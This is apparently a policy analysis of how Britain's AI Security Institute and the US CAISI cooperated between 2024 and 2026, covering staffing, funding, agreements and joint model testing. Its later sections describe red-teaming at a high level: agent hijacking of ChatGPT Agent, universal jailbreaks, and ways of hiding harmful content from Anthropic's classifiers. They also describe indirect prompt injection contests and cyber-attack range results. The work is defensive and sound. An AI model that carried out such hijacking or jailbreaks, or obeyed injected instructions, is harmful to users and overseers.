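Jade Leung gave AISI more continuity than any of its directors. Her appointment as chief technology officer was announced in May 2024, before the first joint tests, and she held the post until the end of September 2026. She was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, which gave AISI direct access to the top of government that CAISI lacked. She gave up both full-time jobs because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), but stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

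Leung and Christiano held senior technical posts at the UK and US institutes, respectively, from the joint tests of 2024, through both renamings, until at least the summer of 2026. That doesn't prove they worked together closely, but each institute kept a senior person with long experience there.

By 30 November 2026 AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It is unclear when they took over from Beaumont.

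### Money and headcount

After the renaming, Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The White House had nevertheless given the institute many more tasks.

CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which it could spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The government had approved the loan for US AISI before the renaming, for purposes that included testing AI models and their safeguards. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the loan brought CAISI's funding for 2026 to about $15 million. About a third of that funding therefore came from the loan, which was due to run out at the end of September.

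The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress thought $26 million would pay for a limited CAISI that could run basic evaluations but would skip many secondary tasks. It estimated that doing everything in the Action Plan related to preparing for advanced AI would cost $84 million a year.

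NIST doesn't give a headcount for CAISI on its careers page, but the budget allows a rough estimate. The Institute for Progress put the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year. At that rate, the $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. CAISI could have more staff if other agencies lent it employees or if its average salary were lower.

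Hiring had also stopped by the autumn of 2026. After the Action Plan came out, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* had invited AI experts to take federal jobs or come as guest researchers. On the careers page that NIST updated on 30 September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring. NIST didn't give a reason, but the end of the loan may be one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told Congress that summer that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at private companies.

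AISI grew over the same period. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. By 2026 it claimed more than 100, according to AI Directory, a website about AI. That isn't a strong source, but the number fits Transformer's finding that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer also reported that AISI had almost six times the funding, which would be a little under $90 million a year if the comparison was with CAISI's $15 million.

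British salaries were also lower than those in the private sector. But in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged that AISI had still been effective at bringing technical talent into government, and called its technical staff "its most critical asset".

The table separates changes before each renaming from those that came later.

| Period | American institute | AISI |
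|---|---|---|
| Before the British renaming (to 14 February 2025) | Kelly leaves as director on 5 February | Leung is chief technology officer |
| Between the two renamings (to 3 June 2025) | NIST dismisses 73 staff on 3 March, none of them technical | Leung remains |
| After both renamings (June 2025 to summer 2026) | Burns chosen and dropped, April 2026; Fall serves from April to July; Raman becomes acting director in July | Former GCHQ official becomes interim director, September 2025 |
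| After CAISI became CAISSI (by 30 September 2026) | Permanent director: not clear | Leung becomes vice-chair at the end of September; de Zoete and Burnikell are directors by 30 November |
| Funding in 2026 | About $15 million | Almost six times as much; exact figure not clear |
| Staff in 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's; exact number not clear | More than 100 technical staff; total not clear |

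The renamings seem to have caused little of this turnover. Kelly had already left, the White House's quarrel with Anthropic counted against Burns, and Leung left her job for personal reasons.

### What the companies agreed to

In a voluntary testing agreement, a company offers a government access to its models and usually gets expert testing in return. For example, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, they cover evaluations before release, further assessments afterwards, and joint research on security.

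CAISI noted that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators could use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. But as Transformer pointed out, AI companies have no legal duty to listen to CAISI.

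The older American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. Both companies were still working with CAISI in September 2025, after Kelly had left and Lutnick had renamed the institute. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Digital Watch didn't name the companies, but they were most likely OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House published the plan in July 2025, so CAISI must have finished renegotiating after that.

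It is unclear what wording changed. The reasons CAISI gave suggest that the revised agreements put more weight on national security and on understanding international competition in AI, as the new ones do.

The US may also have dropped its plan to work with AISI on feedback to the companies, which would matter more to Britain. That plan accompanied the 2024 agreements, but Digital Watch's summary of the 2026 announcement mentions experts from across the US government and no foreign partner. A short summary could easily omit a foreign partner, and the US often shares secrets with Britain, so classified testing need not exclude British staff. Still, the published case for the agreements had come to focus more on national interests.

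The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI seem to have remained in place, although the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about them soon after the announcement. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. At the end of September, NIST still listed managing agreements with frontier developers among the institute's duties, and said that leading companies were working with it to evaluate their most capable models before deployment.

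It is less clear what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised the UK's AISI in writing. Both gave it early access to models in 2024. The UK government's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was mainly about public services, so it doesn't settle the question. In 2026 both companies credited AISI with finding vulnerabilities in new models, so it clearly still had access.

On 11 December 2025 the AI Security Institute announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the institute described as an expansion of their existing collaboration. In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with the institute and CAISI together.

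In autumn 2026, AISI lost privileged access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold back new models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recounted. Whatever the companies had agreed with AISI didn't prevent this.

### Microsoft's two agreements

Microsoft is the most useful case because it made agreements with both institutes at the same time and described them together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. If developers' agreements were going to provide for joint British and American testing, it would have been easy to do so in these.

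Microsoft would work with CAISI and the rest of NIST on better methods for "adversarial assessments", in which evaluators deliberately try to make a system misbehave to learn how it can be misused and when it fails. The partners would develop shared datasets, frameworks and procedures so that other evaluators could repeat the tests. They would also build on Microsoft's tools for detecting compromised models, work related to CAISI's task of looking for backdoors.

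Microsoft and AISI would study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and how well safeguards work against them. They would also research how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. That research is part of the societal work that AISI kept in 2025 but CAISI's new tasks left out.

The two lists closely match the institutes' separate remits, but they overlap because it is difficult to study the misuse of a model without studying the safeguards meant to prevent it. Microsoft said both agreements include work to test its frontier models and assess safeguards. Evaluators in London and Washington could ask the company for access to the same model to answer much the same question.

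Microsoft described no joint test by the two institutes, no shared schedule and no arrangement for either to see the other's results. The only body it named that could bring them together was the International Network, the group of government AI institutes that both belong to. Microsoft said it would help advance shared priorities and testing methods through the network, which is a much looser commitment than a plan for both institutes to test the same model before its release.

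As Microsoft described the agreements, the two institutes will work in parallel, but the agreements themselves could include terms on sharing results that its announcement left out. Parallel work isn't such a large departure from 2024, although the institutes then had access to the same model in the same period and published their results together. Nothing Microsoft announced would stop them from doing so again, but they would have to arrange it themselves.

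### What kept the testing going

The contracts do little to explain why the joint testing continued. The American ones changed within two years, the British ones couldn't guarantee access when the White House objected, and a company that wanted to stop could have done so. The contracts did make cooperation easier by settling in advance who could see a model and on what terms, so staff didn't have to work this out again before every release.

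Staffing below director level explains more. Experienced evaluators know how to get a model's best performance, which results to distrust, and whom to call at a company when the software breaks. NIST spared its technical staff in March 2025, and AISI roughly tripled its own between 2024 and 2026. If the February predictions about US AISI had come true, few people would have been left to carry out a new agreement with Microsoft.

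The companies' interest in testing probably mattered at least as much. Microsoft said it signed because testing for national security risks needs expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Even a company with excellent hackers can't easily hire someone who knows what a hostile intelligence service can currently do. Companies can also use government tests to reassure their customers.

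Anthropic's experience is the hardest test of this explanation. The US government had declared the company a security risk, dropped one of its former researchers as head of CAISI, and imposed export controls on its Mythos and Fable models. Even so, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company, according to Transformer. Anthropic may have felt it had little choice, so its cooperation may not have been fully voluntary. But its staff and CAISI's kept working together through a political fight that could easily have stopped them.

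### Sharing work between unequal partners

AISI's advantage over CAISI in testing is probably smaller than its advantage in budget. It has almost six times CAISI's budget and a little over three times its staff, which gives it nearly twice as much to spend per person. But some of that money goes to outside researchers, such as through the 20 grants it announced in April 2025 for work on making society more resilient to AI. CAISI can also borrow experts from other agencies through its taskforce, and their salaries may not appear in its budget. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is a lot for such a small organisation.

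Still, CAISI has to divide its staff among many jobs that AISI doesn't have, and joint tests compete with those jobs for staff. The Institute for Progress thought that even a CAISI with $26 million a year would have "limited ability to engage with industry and international partners", and in 2026 CAISI had little more than half that amount.

The obvious way to share the work would be for AISI to do more of the slow, expert probing that follows a surprising result, while CAISI contributed fast automated tests and classified knowledge. CAISI's Frontier Assessment team is already building systems to run large evaluations quickly. This split would reduce duplication, but the US government would then rely on a foreign government for much of its detailed knowledge of American models, which many American officials might find hard to accept. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research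 organisation, told Transformer that he wanted the US "to be able to do stuff that UK AISI does".

AISI could also lend staff to CAISI, since staff exchange was one of the aims of the 2024 memorandum. One stated purpose of the San Francisco office that AISI opened in 2024 was to work closely with the American institute, which now has an office there too. But NIST requires its employees there to be US citizens, so CAISI couldn't hire a British evaluator directly. The guest researcher arrangements that NIST offered to AI experts might get around this, though it is unclear whether anyone from AISI has used them.

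## Does the 2024 memorandum still govern the cooperation?

The 2024 memorandum, in which the British and American governments planned five joint activities, including staff exchange, probably still stands. Neither government appears to have ended, renewed or replaced it, and in March 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had agreements in place with CAISI. But the memorandum was only a statement of intentions, and in September 2025 the governments signed a newer one, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which describes the institutes' partnership quite differently. The US paused the newer deal three months later over a trade dispute.

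### What the governments signed in 2024

Michelle Donelan described the memorandum to the House of Commons two weeks after she and Gina Raimondo signed it (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). The five joint activities were a shared approach to evaluations, a joint test, staff exchanges, information sharing and technical research. The institutes would also work with other countries on international standards for safety testing.

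In the UK government's summary, the institutes "intend to" do each of the five things, which is the usual wording when governments don't want to create legal obligations. If one side had done nothing, the other could have complained but not gone to court.

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the partnership would "take effect immediately". Neither its announcement nor the British summary gives an end date or a procedure for leaving, but the summary covers only the "key elements" of the memorandum, so the full text may contain both. The governments planned to keep looking for new ways to collaborate "on an ongoing basis", which suggests that they wanted an open-ended arrangement.

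The memorandum is non-binding, so it is hard to tell whether it is still in effect. A government normally has to give notice to leave a treaty, but such a memorandum can lapse without any announcement if officials stop acting on it.

The renamings alone didn't end the memorandum. Donelan told MPs that she and Raimondo had signed "on behalf of the UK and the US", so the promises were made by the governments, and renaming the offices that carry them out doesn't cancel them. The changes of government were a bigger threat. Both ministers' parties had lost power by the end of January 2025, and the new governments could have dropped the memorandum without breaking any law. The British government's website now labels the summary as a publication of the Sunak government, which is routine for old documents and doesn't signal a withdrawal.

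Under the memorandum, the institutes would share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", a condition that may matter more than any of the points above. The most important contracts are probably those with developers, who decide what an institute may pass on about an unreleased model. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with developers by May 2026. It is unclear whether the new versions restrict what it can tell a foreign government. If they do, the institutes can share less than they could in 2024, even though the memorandum has not changed.

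### The minister's answer in March 2026

On 19 March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a question in the Lords about AISI's international partnerships. She said AISI "has agreements in place with" CAISI, Singapore's institute and other partners to formalise cooperation on AI security, according to Parallel Parliament. She didn't name the agreements.

The 2024 memorandum is the most likely candidate for the agreement she meant, though she could have meant an arrangement that neither government has published. She can hardly have meant only the Technology Prosperity Deal, because the US had paused it in December and her own government was still talking about resuming work on it. She also used CAISI's new name, so she thought the agreement still applied after the US institute was renamed.

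That is thin evidence, but it does count against the idea that Britain regards the partnership as over.

### What the Technology Prosperity Deal changed

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Little of it concerns testing AI. The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, also covers nuclear reactors, fusion, quantum computing and 6G networks. The institutes come last among the eight areas it lists for collaboration on AI, after research programmes, a space partnership, and exports of chips, data centres and models.

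The governments gave CAISI and AISI "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would work towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange talent.

The clause does not mention a joint test. The institutes could still run one, since its three activities are only examples and testing a model is the main way to find out what it can do. The governments also wrote, in their introduction to the AI section, that they would use their expertise in "metrology and evaluations" to encourage adoption and improve their security. But the 2024 wording was better in that it set a minimum of one joint test, and anyone could check whether the institutes had done it. Checking whether they have worked "towards best practices" is much harder.

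The vocabulary had also changed. In 2025 the governments wrote about the "safety" of nuclear power but not of AI, for which they preferred "secure" and "security". This fits AISI's new name and Howard Lutnick's description of CAISI that June.

On staff, the newer text is stronger. The institutes would be "exchanging talent", not just exploring whether to do so.

The White House's announcement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the two institutes. The Trump administration therefore wanted to keep the partnership it had inherited, but with a different focus. When he renamed the American institute, Lutnick had not made clear that the administration wanted to keep the partnership.

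The governments stated that they did not intend the deal "to alter or affect any existing agreements" between them. If the 2024 memorandum counts as an existing agreement, the deal did not replace it. But the sentence may not cover the memorandum, because diplomats often reserve the word "agreement" for binding treaties, and the drafters called the contents of the deal itself "understandings".

I don't think the objection gets very far, even if it is right about the word.

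Nothing in the deal cancels the memorandum. Both texts are non-binding, and they can coexist because they don't conflict. The institutes could carry out everything in both.

Like the memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal creates no legal obligations. Unlike the memorandum's published terms, it is tied to trade talks: it "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the wider trade deal under which the US would lower some tariffs on Britain. The institutes' cooperation therefore came to depend, at least on paper, on talks about matters such as steel and food.

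Either government can leave the 2024 memorandum by giving written notice. If the two governments can't agree on an end date, it ends 180 days after the notice. It has no procedure for a pause.

### The pause and the slow return

The US paused the deal anyway, though the reported complaints were not about AI testing. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported that British officials confirmed the pause in mid-December 2025 and that American concerns centred on Britain's digital regulation and food standards. According to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025), the British side said Washington had pushed for trade concessions outside the technology partnership.

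Britain seems to have still been setting up arrangements for the deal when the pause came. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that a working group of ministers would oversee the deal and meet within six months of its becoming operative, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025). In November he was still explaining which departments were responsible for carrying it out, Parallel Parliament also reported.

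Narayan's answers became vaguer after the pause. On 14 January 2026 he described the deal as "a political and policy-level understanding", according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). Five days later an MP asked the government whether it or the US had suspended work on the deal. Narayan didn't say yes or no in his reply of 27 January, published on Parallel Parliament, but he looked forward to "resuming work". That wording came close to confirming that work had stopped. By 26 February he was reporting regular discussions with Washington about how to run the joint projects and when to deliver them, according to Parallel Parliament.

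MPs kept asking about the working group. In April Narayan mentioned more discussions and a meeting on quantum technology in London, but no group, according to Parallel Parliament. The government's answer on 5 June, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), referred to "ministerial-level discussions" and again named no group or members. The group was due to meet within six months of the deal becoming operative, which would have been by 18 March if the deal became operative on the day Trump and Starmer signed it. Either the governments missed that deadline or the six months had not started.

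Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the deal had returned to negotiation by late October, but that its revival "remains partial". The governments still disagreed about Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and American officials have long argued that it discriminates against American companies. Ventura (2026) wrote in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that Britain had signalled in August that it might reconsider the tax, after the Trump administration warned that its threat of a 100% tariff was "not a bluff".

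So the deal has only partly resumed, and it is unclear whether the clause on the institutes is among the parts that have. The two governments can evidently still start some new cooperation on AI without first settling their trade dispute over the tax. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the British and American defence ministries were setting up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

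### How the commitments compare

The table compares each 2024 commitment with the closest 2025 wording. The last column covers public evidence from the whole period, so an entry there doesn't mean the institutes acted because of either text.

| 2024 commitment | 2025 wording | Public evidence that the institutes did it |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes | Work towards best practices in metrology and standards for AI models | Partial: they shared methods in 2024, and US AISI adapted its cyber tests to AISI's Inspect software |
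| Run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | No joint test named | Strong: in 2024 they went further and tested two models before release |
| Do technical research on AI safety together, and help align policy | Improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities | Some joint technical work in 2024 and 2025; little sign of aligned policy |
| Explore staff exchanges | Exchange talent between the institutes | No clear case of an exchange |
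| Share information across their activities, within laws and contracts | Not mentioned in the clause on the institutes | Clear for 2024, when AISI passed on test results; the extent since then is unclear |
| Work with other governments on international standards for safety testing | Standards work between the two institutes | Both belong to the International Network, which AISI coordinates |

The institutes did best on the joint test, the commitment that was easiest to check. They have shown the least progress on staff exchange, even though the governments strengthened the wording of that commitment in 2025. The stronger wording doesn't help much because NIST's hiring rules exclude British citizens and the US has paused the deal.

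Shared infrastructure has lasted better, perhaps because it needs little diplomacy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, now use Inspect. The software is open source, so an American evaluator can download it whatever happens in the trade talks. Its use in the US is therefore only weak evidence that anyone is still following the memorandum.

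### What Britain's newer agreements contain

Britain's memorandum with Australia gives an idea of what AISI now wants from a partner outside a trade deal. On 25 May 2026 Narayan went to Canberra to sign it with Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes would share information on frontier models, including how attackers might use them, and work together on best practice for evaluations. In the same announcement, the government promised to "open the door to staff exchanges".

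The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) adds joint research into ways to "measure, test and manage risks", and support for the International Network. Neither government mentioned a specific joint test, so the lack of one in the Technology Prosperity Deal looks less like a deliberate American snub. But Australia was still setting up its institute, which could hardly have promised to test a frontier model alongside AISI, whereas CAISI and AISI had already done so twice.

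The Australian memorandum is much closer to the 2024 text than to the Technology Prosperity Deal. It provides for information sharing, joint research and, tentatively, staff exchanges, and the governments kept "safety" in the title alongside "security". The British government evidently still favoured the 2024 model more than a year after it renamed AISI. The different emphasis of the American deal probably has more to do with US priorities, or with the difficulty of covering a partnership between two technical bodies in a single clause of a much larger agreement.

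On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) that they were renewing their May 2024 partnership on AI safety. They named the earlier agreement, said they were building on it, and added plans to explore "coordinated evaluation activities". But the 2024 memorandum with the US, signed about a month before the Canadian partnership, doesn't appear to have received a similar renewal.

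### Does it govern, or only survive?

The least supported answer is that the Technology Prosperity Deal has replaced the memorandum. The governments said they didn't mean to affect existing agreements, the deal doesn't cover information sharing between the institutes, and the US paused it before much could happen. The deal is still a better guide than the memorandum to what the current US government wants from the partnership. A US official justifying work with AISI in 2026 would probably cite standards and secure innovation rather than the Bletchley commitments.

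The memorandum may survive only on paper, since the institutes may not need it. Donelan told MPs in April 2024, when the memorandum was only two weeks old, that the institutes were "already" working together to align their methods, so the cooperation had started without much help from it. Some of the most sensitive information may also travel by other routes. Baroness Lloyd said that AISI works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners, and the Canadian agreement sends sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and is much older than either institute.

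The memorandum also did not help AISI when the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute, a request that the administration reversed the next month, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request did not breach the published terms, because neither government had promised the other access to unreleased models. The only test they committed to was on a model already available to the public.

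The best evidence that the memorandum had a practical effect is the institutes' joint work in 2025. That September, NIST reported that they had worked together during the year on the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Trump and Starmer didn't sign their deal until 18 September, so most of this work must have come earlier, when the 2024 memorandum was the only public agreement between the two institutes. Staff were still doing the kind of work it described, under a new American president and after at least one of the renamings. They might have done it anyway, but the memorandum gave them a justification for sharing results with a foreign government.

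The 2024 memorandum probably still governs the cooperation in the sense that it permits the institutes' staff to work together, but it never specified which models to test or when, and it can't make either institute take part. It is the only public text between the two governments that commits the institutes to a joint test, so a British official who wanted to arrange another one would do better to cite it than the Technology Prosperity Deal. The official would then have to persuade CAISI's leaders and a developer, neither of whom has to agree.

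## Which models have both institutes tested since, and what came of it?

Since February 2025, both institutes have examined at least four of the same American systems: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5. They found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude and ChatGPT Agent, and the companies have fixed most of the weaknesses they have described. But the institutes have published only one joint report on a model since December 2024. That report, published in July 2026, covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available to the public.

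The real number of models that both institutes have tested is probably higher. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the institute's total at more than 30 models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The number of frontier models is limited, so the two lists must overlap a good deal.

### ChatGPT Agent, from access to repair

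On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is more specific and mostly covers ChatGPT Agent, which the company had released in July.

ChatGPT Agent can carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI, it can use a remote web browser, run code and read files from services such as Google Drive. An attacker who tricks an ordinary chatbot can make it give the user a bad answer, but one who tricks an agent may also gain access to the user's accounts if the agent is logged in to them.

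AISI began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in May, about two months before the release. The work also covered GPT-5, which came out in August. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the models it uses to monitor conversations, and switched off its system for banning accounts so the testers could keep working.

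CAISI had early access too, but used it mainly to learn how the product was built. Its team attacked ChatGPT Agent after the release.

CAISI tested whether an outsider could take control of the agent from its user, while AISI tested whether the user could get dangerous biological help from it. OpenAI didn't describe any task that the two institutes did together.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, its team built an attack that combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness particular to AI agents and succeeded about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent as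 one of its tools.

CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

That is very fast, but it only measures the time from the report to the repair. CAISI was attacking the released system, so customers were presumably using a vulnerable product until the repair. OpenAI didn't say how long that period lasted or whether anyone else had found the flaws. Testing before release would have been better for those customers, though the case is also a good reason to let evaluators keep testing afterwards.

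AISI's team attacked a prototype in repeated rounds, with OpenAI strengthening the safeguards between rounds and meetings about once a week. The team was looking for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get a model to answer many different harmful requests. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining the classifiers that flag harmful content.

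By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks on the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques, and developing the attacks set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. AISI also had inside information that no criminal would have, so its dozen reports don't mean there were a dozen easy ways to get past the safeguards.

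### Anthropic's jailbreak defences

Both institutes have tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), each institute evaluated several versions of the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and testing continued afterwards.

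Anthropic gave testers models whose protection ranged from none to full, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it. It also gave them documents on vulnerabilities it already knew about and let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day.

The testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks and ways to hide harmful material from the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. In September, it was still using one recent jailbreak to improve its defences.

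This is the best candidate for properly joint testing of an American model since 2024, but it is hard to be sure. Anthropic credited most of the discoveries to "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) without saying which government they worked for. It also did not give the number of vulnerabilities, the success rates or the dates of the repairs. If the British and American teams had found the same flaw independently, that would suggest that other skilled attackers could find it too, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

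The institutes' own statements don't help much, because both refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praised a "successful collaboration with CAISI". NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which followed on 25 September, said that CAISI's research and evaluations were "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". This fits Anthropic's account better than OpenAI's, in which the two institutes worked on separate problems.

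### Two public contests

The institutes also worked together on contests in which members of the public try to break AI models. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company that runs them, announced on 2 April 2025 that US AISI had joined AISI's agent red-teaming challenge as a co-judge. Britain had renamed its institute by then and the US hadn't, so the first renaming didn't stop staff from cooperating.

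The American contribution may have been small, because the contest ended four days later. Gray Swan reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models over the month and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time.

Staff from both institutes later helped write *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another Gray Swan contest. The contest concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read while doing its job. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and they hijacked every model at least once.

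CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attack success rates differed sharply between models, and that more capable models weren't always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. An evaluator who breaks a robust model may therefore learn something about many others.

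This paper is the clearest evidence that people at the two institutes were still working together in 2026. Three of its authors are from CAISI and two are from AISI. CAISI helped with the methods of analysis and was to receive data from the contest for use in its own security tests. But employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent government assessment of frontier models.

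### GPT-5.5 and the missing joint report

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2024 joint tests came in April 2026 with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported in the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) that both institutes received two versions before release, one close to the final model and one that refused fewer cyber requests. Both institutes tested the model's cyber abilities. CAISI also tested biology, and AISI tested safeguards.

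In 2024 the institutes tested o1 in much the same way and then published a joint report. This time OpenAI summarised each institute's findings separately.

It described CAISI's cyber results in two sentences and gave no scores. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's experts also tried the model by hand and saw a "marginal increase" in ability over the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex.

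GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level tasks within five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points respectively, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Judging by the scores, there were probably only about 21 of these tasks.

AISI also tested GPT-5.5 in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it, while the best model had completed it three times. GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack on a second range, which simulated an industrial control system. AISI thought the model might be able to attack a small, badly defended company's network by itself once someone had given it access, but noted that its ranges lack many of the defences found in real networks.

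CAISI's experts saw a marginal improvement, while AISI saw a model finish an attack that its predecessors could not. Both could be right, because a small improvement in each skill can make a large difference to a long attack. For example, a model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, and can't retry, will finish about 3% of the time. At 95%, it will finish about 19% of the time. In a joint report, the institutes would have had to compare their results and explain the difference themselves.

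Both institutes may also have worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they examined very different risks. In November 2025, AISI published the results of alignment tests on Anthropic's models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. An Anthropic system card, apparently for the same model, has a section on biology red teaming with CAISI.

### Kimi K3 and the return of the joint report

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. CAISI (2026) published the institutes' joint assessment on 23 July, their first joint report on a model in 19 months. The institutes had good reason to hurry because Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, after which anyone with enough computing power could run it and remove its safeguards.

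The institutes looked only at cyber capabilities, with two main tests. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

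The second was a range called "The Last Ones", apparently the one AISI had used for GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 had done in April. By July, the best American models were finishing it six or seven times out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

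The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone.

This exercise was more joint than those of 2024 in that the institutes gave one set of results under both names. They appear to have combined AISI's range with a statistical method from CAISI's earlier reports. But the scope was much narrower than in 2024, and nothing suggests that Moonshot gave them special access.

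Kimi K3 was also a politically easy choice. Both governments had asked their institutes to test foreign models, and the institutes didn't have to protect an American company's secrets or work to its release date. Peter Kyle had said in Munich that Britain would share such results with allies but not discuss them publicly. In this case, Britain shared the results with an ally and also discussed them publicly.

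The table lists the main cases since February 2025.

| Date | System | American institute | AISI | Access before release? | Joint or parallel? | Who published the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | 22 models in a public contest | Co-judge from 2 April | Co-organiser and judge | Not clear | Joint judging | Gray Swan |
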